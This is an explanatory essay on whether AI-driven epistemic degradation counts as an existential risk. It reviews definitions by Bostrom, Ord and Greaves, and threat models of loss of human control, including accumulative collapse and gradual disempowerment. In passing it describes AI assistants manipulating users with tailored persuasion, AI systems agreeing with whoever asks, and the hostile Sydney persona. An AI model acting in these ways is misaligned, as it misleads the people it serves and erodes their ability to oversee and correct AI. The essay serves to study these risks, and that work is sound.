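# Consequences of Counting Epistemic Degradation as an Existential Risk

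## What existential risk and epistemic degradation mean

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of the value its future could have had. The term dates from the early 2000s, and its first users applied it to dangers like nuclear war, engineered plagues and badly programmed superintelligence. Since about 2022, a number of AI researchers have also applied it to a much slower danger, epistemic degradation, which is a decline in a society's collective ability to form accurate beliefs, reason well and correct its errors. The dispute over whether it qualifies is partly about terminology, but it has practical stakes because people attach consequences to the term.

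### The family of terms

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly. A risk's scope can be personal, local or global. Its severity is endurable if people can recover from the damage or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. Having a car stolen is a personal, endurable risk, while genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are both global and terminal, with an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

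Scholars have since reworded this definition several times, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, still found the notion not completely clear. The following one will do for most purposes.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | Human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | A world government that halts all progress and has surveillance good enough to prevent revolt forever |
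| Existential risk | A risk of an existential catastrophe | The chance that an all-out nuclear war ends civilisation for good |
| Extinction risk | The narrower risk that humanity dies out | An asteroid several kilometres across hits the Earth |
| Global catastrophic risk | A risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity might recover | A world war with conventional weapons |
| Existential risk factor | A condition that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one | Hostility between great powers |

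Writers often confuse the first two rows. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a guide to the vocabulary, quotes a paper on pandemics in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave each pandemic of a certain kind a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". This could mean that one such pandemic in ten thousand would kill everyone, or that one in ten thousand would create some danger of it. The second reading makes little sense, since any global pandemic carries at least a small danger of killing everyone.

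Confusing an existential risk with an existential catastrophe matters because a catastrophe has to destroy nearly everything permanently, while a risk needs only some probability of that happening, given what people know at the time. Bostrom gives the first atomic explosion as the earliest man-made existential risk, because some people worried beforehand that it might ignite the atmosphere. It still counts, even though physicists now know that it could not have. So someone who calls epistemic degradation an existential risk may be making a weak claim, that there is some chance it ends in permanent ruin, or a strong one, that it leads there, and listeners can't tell which from the label alone.

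The obvious alternative is to class epistemic degradation as an existential risk factor, the bottom row of the table. *Existential risk factor*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the term from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). A society that cannot agree on facts might handle a pandemic or an arms race worse, which would raise the odds of catastrophe even if bad collective reasoning never caused one on its own. A risk factor that worsens several risks at once may well deserve more attention than a single small risk.

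### A public that cannot settle a question

Suppose a country approves a new vaccine. A man who reads a bad article and decides the vaccine doesn't work is making an individual error, and his doctor may still change his mind. Two teams of epidemiologists who read the same trial but differ on how long protection lasts are having an ordinary disagreement. Both teams can say what result would settle it, and they will have that result in a couple of years.

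Now suppose that fabricated studies have flooded the medical literature, that nobody can tell the regulator's announcements from imitations, and that each camp consults an AI system that tends to agree with whoever is asking. A large, honest trial then changes almost nobody's mind, because there is no longer any person or institution whose judgment of it every camp would take seriously. The country has lost the means of finding out who is right about the vaccine, even if more people are right than before.

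The case above is invented. Epistemic degradation is damage to a capacity, so it can't be measured by the share of people who are wrong on a given day. A society with good procedures can be wrong about a vaccine for years before correcting itself, and one with bad procedures can be right by luck. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines epistemic risks as risks to humanity's "collective capacity" to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep its information environment healthy.

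A capacity of this kind can also decline without anyone doing anything very wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this process "epistemic erosion" and attributes it to the combined effect of many AI deployments, none of which would undermine shared knowledge alone. For instance, research institutions might each have a sensible reason to use AI tools to publish faster, but the literature then slowly fills with synthetic data and, eventually, with invented citations that lead back to one another. Unlike an asteroid strike, a decline like this has no obvious date, which is much of the reason it is difficult to fit to the older definitions.

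### What it means to stretch a word

Political scientists faced a version of this problem half a century ago. The number of states was growing from about 80 in 1946 toward 150, and scholars were describing all of them with terms developed around Western politics. Giovanni Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, thought scholars were mostly applying these terms badly.

Sartori distinguishes a term's extension, the set of things it applies to, from its intension, the set of properties a thing must have to qualify. Removing one of those properties makes the term cover more cases, but a speaker who uses it conveys less about each. "Civil service" applies only where there is a modern state. "Administration" has fewer requirements and so applies more widely, and "staff", which has fewer still, fits almost any political arrangement. Sartori accepted this kind of broadening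 because the remaining conditions are as precise as before.

Sartori objected to stretching a term, which means applying it to more cases by nominally keeping its conditions but letting them become vague, instead of openly dropping one. He suggested asking what the term excludes. For example, theorists who explained all politics through "groups" never said what would not be a group, so their theory fitted everything, and researchers who used it in fieldwork had to rely on more concrete notions of their own.

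An existential risk is a risk of harm that is worldwide and permanent and that destroys most of the value of the future. If a decline in collective reasoning can meet all three conditions, calling it an existential risk applies the term to a new case without stretching it. Collier and Mahon (1993), following Sartori, call this travelling in *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*. If the decline is not permanent, a speaker could openly drop that condition and use the existing name for the wider class, global catastrophic risk. A speaker stretches the term by keeping the word "existential", which suggests to the audience that something may end forever, without saying whether the decline could be reversed.

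A decent reply to this strictness is that a category can be useful even if its members share no single trait. Collier and Mahon imagine six cases that plainly belong together, each with five of six attributes and each lacking a different one. A scholar who adds the cases one at a time, dropping whichever attribute each new case lacks, has no attributes left after the sixth and loses a useful category. Perhaps extinction, unrecoverable collapse, permanent tyranny and ruined collective reasoning form a category of this kind. That would be a reasonable defence if the category were purely descriptive. It is weaker here because so much of what people do with "existential" depends on permanence in particular, and a case that lacks permanence does not warrant the same treatment.

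### How epistemic degradation came under the label

The literature on existential risk included slow catastrophes from the start. Bostrom divided existential disasters into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (human life goes on but never develops much further), shrieks (it develops, but into something narrow and undesirable) and whimpers. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation, one far beyond present human capacities, changes gradually and irrevocably until almost nothing people value remains. The most likely cause he suggests is evolutionary competition, which would erode values; false belief plays no part in the scenario. The posthuman setting was typical of the time. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the field's first wave to an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview.

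In his 2002 paper, Bostrom classifies stifling cultural or religious eras, such as the "dark ages", as endurable rather than existential risks, even if they cover the whole world, provided that they pass. These eras are probably the closest thing in the paper to epistemic degradation.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano kept the term "whimper" but used it for a different scenario. Machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure. Persuading a voter is easy to measure, whereas helping the voter work out whom to support is not. So, in this scenario, companies get better at manipulating customers and legislatures get better at seeming to solve problems, until human reasoning "gradually stops being able to compete" and people lose any real influence over where society goes. Weak collective reasoning now leads to the catastrophe, but the catastrophe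 itself is still the loss of control. Christiano did not call this outcome existential, but Convergence Analysis judged that it would qualify.

Two works from June 2022 treated epistemics as a separate category. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, listed it with science, cooperation, power and values as areas that AI could change for a long time, for better or worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, went further and listed "eroded epistemics" among eight speculative hazards and failure modes. They meant that a flood of misinformation or highly persuasive AI could make people less rational. Their list also includes the enfeeblement of people who have handed too much over to machines, and AI systems that pursue badly specified goals.

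They write that the eight items "contribute to" existential risk, which is how one describes a risk factor. They say that value lock-in, where one group locks everyone into its values, could curtail humanity's long-term potential. Under eroded epistemics, they mention damaged collective decisions, radicalised individuals, derailed moral progress and the loss of a shared reality, but they don't claim that any of these would be permanent. Still, a reader who finds eroded epistemics in a paper on "x-risk", a few lines from weaponised AI, could easily conclude that it is an existential risk in itself.

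Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues explicitly that catastrophe can come slowly. It contrasts accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up past a critical threshold, with Ord's picture of catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) ties "collective cognitive atrophy" to that process. Yang and colleagues, including Kasirzadeh, conclude more modestly that humanity's ability to get through AI risks and other risks may depend on how epistemically resilient its institutions are, which is again a claim about a risk factor. The wider use of "existential risk" therefore covers more than one position, and some of the researchers cited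 for it make claims that the narrow vocabulary can already express.

### Three jobs for one label

People use "existential risk" to classify outcomes, to rank priorities and to persuade.

Classifying risks as existential requires a boundary, so Convergence Analysis warns against "concept creep". It proposes a separate class for lasting losses of less than the vast majority of humanity's potential, so that nobody has to stretch the definition of existential risk to include them or ignore them.

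Ranking needs more than a border, because the label moves an item to the front of the queue. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* (2013) defends a rule called maxipok: maximise the probability of an okay outcome, where any outcome without an existential catastrophe is okay. Hendrycks and Mazeika get to a similar place with a rough formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

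The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact, so the formula is for thinking about risk rather than calculating it. If a harm is permanent, the ability to cope with it, which is the denominator, is zero, and the risk grows without limit. If a society could repair its collective reasoning within, say, two generations, the denominator stays above zero. The risk may still be very large, but the argument for putting it ahead of everything else no longer holds. The formula also gives the best argument for taking epistemic degradation seriously without calling it an existential risk. Sound collective reasoning is a large part of any society's ability to cope, so its decline shrinks the denominator for every other risk.

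A minister who hears "existential" probably thinks of everyone dying, even if a philosopher's definition is broader. That association helps a speaker who is trying to persuade the minister to pay attention to a neglected problem.

Counting epistemic degradation as an existential risk may help with some uses of the term and hurt others. If slow degradation can become permanent, a classification limited to sudden events will miss real cases. If the damage is always recoverable, the wider label gives it a priority meant for irrecoverable harms. An audience told that bad public reasoning belongs with extinction might worry more about public reasoning or less about extinction.

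## Whether slow erosion fits the definitions of existential catastrophe

Nearly every definition of existential catastrophe allows for a slow one. The harder conditions for epistemic degradation to meet are how much value it destroys and whether the loss lasts, and the definitions differ on both.

### If only extinction counts

Greaves starts with the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, and amends it twice. Humanity will eventually die out whatever happens, if only because the universe will run down, so the concern must be early extinction. And if humans evolved into another species with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling, that would not necessarily be terrible. Her amended version is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Epistemic degradation doesn't meet this definition, because the people in a society that can't settle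 its disputes are still alive.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, show why few researchers limit existential catastrophe to extinction. They imagine a totalitarian regime that makes rebellion impossible and rules the world for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone starves. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe, although the regime had destroyed most of what mattered long before. Something similar could happen with public reasoning. A civilisation might lose the means of settling factual questions, survive for three more centuries, and then be wiped out by an asteroid after failing to agree that it was real. The trouble would have begun three centuries before the impact.

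### Permanent and drastic loss

Bostrom's 2002 definition already covered more than extinction. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) reworded the second half as "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development" and sorted the possibilities into four classes, the first of which is extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

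A society that could no longer settle questions by experiment would presumably stop making much scientific progress, and if this lasted forever it would count as stagnation. Flawed realisation is probably a better fit. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, there would be a serious existential risk of choosing a future that seemed best at the time but turned out to be dismal. A civilisation with mature technology and badly impaired judgment would face the same risk. Bostrom also argues that, because people may be deeply confused about what is valuable, there is great value in preserving "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly". Much of the damage from epistemic degradation is to that ability.

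The requirement of permanence is harder for slow erosion to meet. Bostrom uses "irremediably" to mean that nobody could feasibly fix the flaw afterwards. He expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse must explain why they would not. He adds that the longer a plateau or a cycle of collapse is supposed to last, the more likely something is to break the pattern, for better or worse. To count as permanent, bad public reasoning would have to persist through almost all future generations, not just a couple of centuries. Whether AI could make it persist is a causal question that can't be settled by definition.

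*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) applies the same boundary to AI. It reserves "strict" loss of control for harms from which recovery is impossible and calls anything less "bounded", however much people suffer in the meantime.

### Does a catastrophe need a decisive moment?

In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without mentioning speed. But in a remark that *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* opposes, he contrasts "a single decisive event" with "any combination of events that is bad in sum", and says a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history, "the point where we failed".

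If the remark is part of the definition, slow erosion doesn't seem to qualify. But Ord's own examples, several of which Convergence Analysis collects, suggest that the remark isn't part of it. On climate change, he worries that people alive now might all but lock in a disaster that comes much later, and he dates such a catastrophe by its point of no return. He would also count locking in the present state of civilisation as an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds it, and compares this to parents deciding not to educate a child, where nobody suffers at first. He also lists worlds that "forever fail to recognise some key form of harm or injustice". This is an epistemic failure, and the people living in such a world would never notice a decisive event.

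So the remark is best read as a claim about when potential is lost, not about how long the causes took to build up. This makes the dispute with Kasirzadeh smaller than it looks. In her accumulative hypothesis, disruptions weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse", and a triggering event is a fairly decisive moment. Ord's definition and his remark conflict more clearly in cases with no trigger or threshold. If the chance of ever repairing public reasoning fell from 90% to 5% over a century, at a roughly steady pace, most of humanity's potential might be lost without humanity failing at any particular point. The definition would include this case and the remark would exclude it. Ord presumably wanted to avoid calling every long run of bad news a catastrophe. That worry is sensible, but it concerns what counts as a single event.

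A bigger difficulty is the word "potential", for which Greaves considers three meanings. If it means the value of the best future that is still possible, almost nothing can destroy it. She describes a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow. The best possible future is as good as before, since the dictatorship might fall, yet most people would want to call the takeover an existential catastrophe. Epistemic degradation would not qualify on this reading as long as some chance of recovery remained.

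Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best available course of action. Greaves objects that in many of the scenarios people fear, humanity doesn't follow that course. The objection is even stronger for epistemic degradation, because a society that reasons badly can't work out what the best course is, and assuming that it follows that course ignores this problem. The remaining option is to define potential as how good the future is likely to be, which makes it equivalent to expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Greaves would rather just say "expected value".

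### Value lost and value expected

Greaves first considers a definition based on the value actually lost, and then one based on expected value. On the first definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody could know at the time whether a decline in public reasoning was an existential catastrophe in this sense, because that would depend on whether later generations recovered. There could still be a high risk that it was.

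This definition also covers some odd cases. Helping someone across the road changes which people are later born, and one of them might found a permanent tyranny a century later. Counting only the harm within the event itself, such as the deaths in a tsunami, would exclude these cases. Greaves points out that it would also exclude standard examples such as a permanent totalitarian takeover, because nearly all of the harm comes in the ages after the takeover. So epistemic degradation can't be ruled out as a catastrophe just because most of its damage would come later. A better objection would be that the damage is too hard to predict from the degradation, which makes probabilities relevant.

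Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They had in mind a regime that takes over and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. Under Bostrom's wording, it is unclear whether such a takeover is an existential catastrophe, and if humanity does escape, the loss turns out not to have been permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition includes the takeover as soon as it happens. A later escape is then a huge gain in expected value, which they call a "eucatastrophe", a word borrowed from Tolkien.

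Greaves makes the idea exact. In slightly simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | The value of each possible course of history |
| p | The probabilities that the evidence supports, for a given observer at a given time |
| E[V, p] | Expected value: the average of V, weighted by p |
| C | The event in question, such as a collapse of public reasoning |
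| p_C | The same probabilities, adjusted to suppose that C happens |
| X | Humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly |
| p_X | The same probabilities, adjusted to suppose that X happens |
| α | The threshold, a large fraction below 1 |

The left side is the expected value that C would destroy. The bracket on the right is the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy, so α is the minimum fraction of that loss that C has to cause. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

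The difficult part is adjusting p to p_C, which can be done in two ways. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance that public reasoning is already beyond repair, which would make the future worth 20, and an 80% chance that it is sound, which would make the future worth 100. The expected value is 84. Let C be the publication of a careful study concluding that repair is impossible. One method is to condition on C, which means asking what the world is probably like given that such a study has come out. The study is strong evidence, so the 20% might rise to 95%, and the expected value would fall to 24. Publishing the study would then count as an existential catastrophe.

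Imaging on C means asking what would happen if the study were published, holding fixed whatever its publication would not cause. Formally, it moves the probability of each possible world without C to the worlds that might have come about if C had happened, in proportion to their chances. Publishing the study causes no damage, so the 20% probability and the expected value of 84 don't change. Greaves prefers imaging because it separates causing a disaster from learning of one. In her example, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows. The catastrophe is the takeover, not the public's discovery of the truth years later. Her preference is fairly weak, since counting the discovery as a catastrophe wouldn't obviously lead anyone to waste resources.

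Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also warns that under a definition based on expected value, learning that the universe is much smaller than people thought could count as an existential catastrophe. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one of the paper's authors explained that it specifies objective probabilities to prevent this.

Greaves uses the probabilities that the evidence supports, even if nobody is thinking clearly enough to work them out. This choice matters especially for epistemic degradation, which damages people's ability to judge probabilities. If the test used people's beliefs instead, it would register no loss when the public had been lulled into complacency, and a frightening hoax might make it show a nearly total loss.

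### A collapse in numbers

Let the present expected value of the future be 100 and its value after extinction 0, and set α at 0.5. An event then has to cost more than 50 to qualify. Suppose a collapse of public reasoning would have a 40% chance of permanently destroying 80% of the future's value, and would otherwise heal completely. If it happened, expected value would be

0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 68

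The loss is 32, so the collapse fails the test, even though a two in five chance of losing most of the future is appalling. If the chance of permanent damage is 70%, the sum becomes

0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44

The loss is now 56, and the collapse qualifies. The dividing line is at 62.5%. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones to within ten percentage points, and probably not to within thirty. Two people who agree about nearly everything could therefore disagree about whether the collapse qualifies.

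They could also disagree about α. If it is 0.9, the loss has to exceed 90. This collapse destroys only 80, so it wouldn't qualify even if the damage were certain to be permanent. Ord leaves his threshold vague but writes that "very little remains" of humanity's potential after an existential catastrophe, which sounds closer to 0.9 than to 0.5. Greaves thinks a vague threshold is appropriate for a vague concept. That is reasonable in philosophy, but it means we can't use the definition to decide whether a case like this one counts.

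If the collapse with a 70% chance of permanence happens but society luckily recovers, it still counts as an existential catastrophe under the expected-value test, but not under the test of value actually lost. Greaves's final definition adds the word "permanent", mainly to exclude a far-fetched case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people and everything returns to normal by 2200. The word also excludes a dreadful but passing dark age. Greaves still wants to include the dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow, so "permanent" can't exclude every case with some hope of recovery. A collapse with a 30% chance of recovery falls between the dark age and the dictatorship, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it counts.

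### Forty years of small losses

The collapse above was a single event, but erosion is usually a series of small losses. If the expected value of the future falls by 3% a year for forty years, about 30% of it remains (0.97^40 ≈ 0.30). The total loss of about 70% exceeds a threshold of 50%, although no single year's loss comes near it.

Greaves's alternative definition compares expected value at two dates, using objective chances instead of an observer's evidence. It suits slow change better, but someone has to pick the dates. With losses of 3% a year, the erosion counts as a catastrophe over any window of 23 years or more, but not over 22 years or less. Nothing about public reasoning makes 23 years a natural unit. The number of catastrophes is just as arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that a totalitarian takeover followed by the loss of the last hope of escape would be two existential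 catastrophes. By the same logic, 46 years of this erosion would contain two successive catastrophes, although no year was much worse than the one before.

The obvious fix is to treat the whole decline as one event and let C stand for all forty years. The inequality allows this, but people could then group any forty years of assorted misfortunes in the same way, which Ord's remark about a decisive event seems meant to prevent. Erosion with a common cause and a steady direction is more plausibly one event than a random group of misfortunes is, but anyone who treats it as one has to defend that judgment about causes.

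The yearly losses also have to be unexpected, because expected value already accounts for everything there is reason to expect. If the decline were predictable from the evidence in the first year, the future would be worth about 30 from the start, and the passing years would subtract nothing. Forty losses of 3% therefore require forty bad surprises in a row. An observer who had watched ten of them, with expected value down to 74, ought to start expecting the other thirty. The estimate would then drop to 30 at once, and that drop would reflect only new information.

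Foresight affects sudden events too. Suppose the future is worth 100 without the collapse and 44 with it. If people had already given the collapse a 30% chance, expected value beforehand would be about 83. The collapse would lower that value by 39, a little under half, so it would fail the test that it passed when nobody expected it, even though the harm is the same. Greaves argues more generally that an event which is already nearly certain can't count as a catastrophe, because it is close to being the status quo. A similar puzzle arises for past disasters, whose effects today's probabilities already include. One answer she offers is to judge an event by the probabilities that held just before it.

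The inequality fits slow erosion best when the decline is avoidable. If each year's loss depends on a choice that could have been made differently, such as a regulator's decision or a company's product, then each loss lowers humanity's chances. If nobody can stop the decline, those chances fell earlier, when it became unstoppable, which corresponds to Ord's point of no return.

### Objections to the broad definition

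Some critics object to any definition that goes beyond extinction. In a footnote, Greaves admits some sympathy with readers who dislike the word "existential" for cases that are not obviously about the existence of anything. She replies that this is a reason to find another word, since the broader concept would still need a definition. She also suggests that the concept does concern the existence of something, a flourishing future. Her first reply is better. Any loss ends the existence of something, so the second would justify calling almost any loss existential.

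Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, argues that how long civilisation lasts and how good life is within it are separate questions, and that using one label for both invites confusion. If a civilisation lived happily on Earth until the sun died and never spread into space, that would count as an existential catastrophe. A worldwide change of mind about population ethics would, in effect, also count if it led people to stop caring about creating as many good lives as possible. Arepo also considers the category "unrecoverable" unnecessary. Most supposedly permanent states are bad mainly because they keep humanity on Earth until something kills it, so they are cases of premature extinction. If "unrecoverable" only means "unlikely to recover", almost any setback qualifies to some degree, and Arepo attributes a little of this risk even to the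 2008 financial crisis.

The usual reply is that threats to humanity's survival and threats to the quality of its future are both called existential risks because either could destroy most of the future's value, and people choosing between projects need to compare them. Arepo also wants to compare them, but by estimating expected value directly, without using a category that has a cutoff. This proposal is attractive for epistemic degradation because a researcher could estimate how much the decline lowers humanity's prospects without first deciding whether it crosses a cutoff, and the problem with 23-year windows would disappear. However, laws and research budgets often need a cutoff.

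Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the values built into definitions of existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without much new technology, and they doubt many people would accept that. Ord tries to stay neutral by leaving "potential" open. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to a potential that hasn't been defined. They think Ord's abstract wording hides values instead of removing them, whereas Bostrom is at least open about his. They also object that the definitions don't specify how severe a loss must be or how likely it must be to last. They would separate the study of extinction and global catastrophe from the ethics of which futures are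 worth having.

Defenders largely concede that these definitions depend on values. Bostrom calls existential risk a partly evaluative notion, but expects general agreement on the clearest cases, such as a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem. Cotton-Barratt and Ord let "value" mean whatever people care about, and in the online discussion one of them said it was appropriate for the answer to depend on one's moral framework.

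This dispute is less of a problem for epistemic degradation than for some other candidates. People who disagree about space settlement can still agree that humanity should be able to find out what is true and change its mind, and Ord's Long Reflection would be impossible without that ability. But Cremer and Kemp's question about severity still needs an answer. If people reasoned badly forever but lived in peace and comfort, someone who cares mostly about happiness might say that little of the future's value had been lost, while someone who cares about knowledge and self-government might say that nearly all of it had.

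### Outcome, pathway or factor

Epistemic degradation could be related to existential catastrophe in three ways. First, it could be the catastrophe itself. People would survive, perhaps in comfort, but could never again correct their most important mistakes, and most of what the future could have held would be lost as a result. The nearest example in the literature is Ord's world that never recognises a great injustice. This is the strongest of the three claims, and it requires the degradation to meet every condition in the definition by itself.

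Slow epistemic erosion could also be a pathway to some other catastrophe. In the scenario in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, set in 2040, fabricated content has made rational public debate nearly impossible and people can no longer trust even private messages. There are also mass surveillance, attacks on power grids and the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The feared outcome is an irreversible collapse of civilisation, with bad collective reasoning as one of several causes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise names extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as its three endpoints, none of which consists of false belief. However, its account of disempowerment includes the permanent loss of the mechanisms by which people could regain influence, and working public debate is plausibly one of those.

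Slow epistemic erosion could instead be only a risk factor, in which case better reasoning would lower the danger from a pandemic or a war without removing the source of that danger.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone understands society well enough to separate direct risks from risk factors so neatly, and the expected-value definition blurs the line further. A risk factor that reduced humanity's prospects by more than half would satisfy Greaves's inequality at α = 0.5, and so would itself count as an existential catastrophe. Still, calling epistemic degradation a risk factor, a pathway or an outcome requires different evidence in each case. To show that it is a risk factor, a researcher needs to find that societies that reason badly handle dangers worse, and history offers plenty of cases to study. The pathway claim needs a plausible causal chain from bad reasoning to a catastrophe. The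 outcome claim needs an explanation of why no later generation could ever reverse the degradation.

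## How gradual change could end in permanent loss of human control

Two papers give the most detailed accounts of how a slow process involving AI could end in existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh describes a civilisation that weakens until it collapses. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe one that keeps running, possibly very efficiently, while people lose all influence over it. Epistemic degradation plays a part in both accounts, but many of the steps they describe do not depend on it.

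### Small harms and a final shock

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many different AI systems cause harms that are limited and survivable on their own.
2. The economy, politics and the military depend on one another, so harm in one spreads to parts of the others.
3. Harms from different sources make one another worse.
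4. As the harms build up, society gets worse at correcting itself.
5. Past some threshold, a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes failures that spread from system to system.
6. Civilisation never recovers.

The general mechanism is familiar from smaller networks. A failing power station can overload its neighbours, and one faulty trade can set off a chain of automatic responses in a financial market. It is much less clear that society as a whole has a threshold beyond which failures spread like this. Kasirzadeh leaves locating it to other research, so nobody can yet say how close any society is to it.

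She calls her 2040 scenario the "perfect storm MISTER", after the threats it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Epistemic harm begins early in the scenario. AI assistants adapt their persuasion to each user, and each success makes that user easier to influence next time. Convincing fakes then undermine the institutions that used to verify documents. Surveillance also does some epistemic damage, because people who suspect they are being watched keep their opinions to themselves.

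Most of the other factors have little to do with belief. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories design pathogens. The richest 0.1% come to control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy splits into an American and a Chinese bloc with separate technology and finance.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, markets crash and riots break out. Epistemic harm contributes again here, probably more than at any other stage, because years of fabricated news have left people too suspicious to cooperate in restoring order. Countries can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

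Without the epistemic harms in this scenario, the grids would still fail, but trusted governments could ration fuel and organise repairs, and the disaster would probably end. The epistemic harms alone, without the cyberattack, would leave people in a distrustful and badly governed world that hadn't collapsed. So epistemic degradation contributes mainly by weakening society's ability to correct itself. Other problems, such as government bankruptcy, could also weaken that ability.

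The scenario is a less convincing illustration of how a modest shock could end civilisation. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents is a large shock, and it would be a disaster even for a well-functioning society.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. Their answer is that these systems need people. Slightly rearranged, the argument is:

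1. The economy, culture and the state serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, and partly because they can't run without human labour, thought and consent.
3. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, and competition will push companies, states and individuals to use it.
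4. Once these systems no longer need people, they will drift away from what people want.
5. The systems affect one another, so when people lose influence over one, they find it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. People end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and they can't undo this.

The most original claim is that companies and states serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. To make money, companies therefore have to sell things people want, mostly to customers who earned their money by working. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Countries that live off oil partly show what happens when this need weakens, because a government with oil revenue depends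 less on its citizens and can ignore them more easily. A state that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would have even less reason to listen to its citizens.

None of this requires an AI system that seeks power. Each company or ministry only has to replace people with AI wherever doing so benefits it, and any that refuse lose out to the rest.

Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but they direct a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks rich by standard measures.

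### How a change in culture could reach the state

In this argument, culture includes beliefs, values and practices as well as art and media. To see how cultural changes might affect the state, imagine a country considering a law that requires a human official to approve every decision to cut someone's welfare benefits.

The process begins harmlessly, with people turning to AI companions, tutors and news summaries because these are cheap, patient and always available. At this stage people may have no false beliefs about the welfare law, and many may be better informed than before.

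AI then begins to affect which ideas spread. In the past, ideas needed people to pass them on, and communities that adopted ruinous ideas tended to fail. This limited how much harm a popular idea could do. AI systems can write and repeat ideas without that limit, and they also learn from one another's output. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about the exchanges, and the persona entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little damage, but it may be an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily.

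Companies that sell automated welfare systems have a reason to oppose the law. With AI, they can try thousands of messages on different audiences and keep the ones that work. The law's supporters can do the same, but companies replacing workers will usually have more to spend than the workers. Arguments improve faster than people learn to recognise the tricks in them. We need experiments to find out how persuasive AI is, but the tobacco industry did something similar for decades with ordinary advertising and lobbying.

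Public opinion shifts, votes follow, and the law fails. The ministry replaces its officials, so the state has fewer employees who might refuse a cruel instruction. The companies earn more from the new contracts and can spend some of the money on the next campaign.

A government could respond by regulating political content made with AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this may only move the problem, because the state would gain power over how citizens understand the world just as it came to depend on them less.

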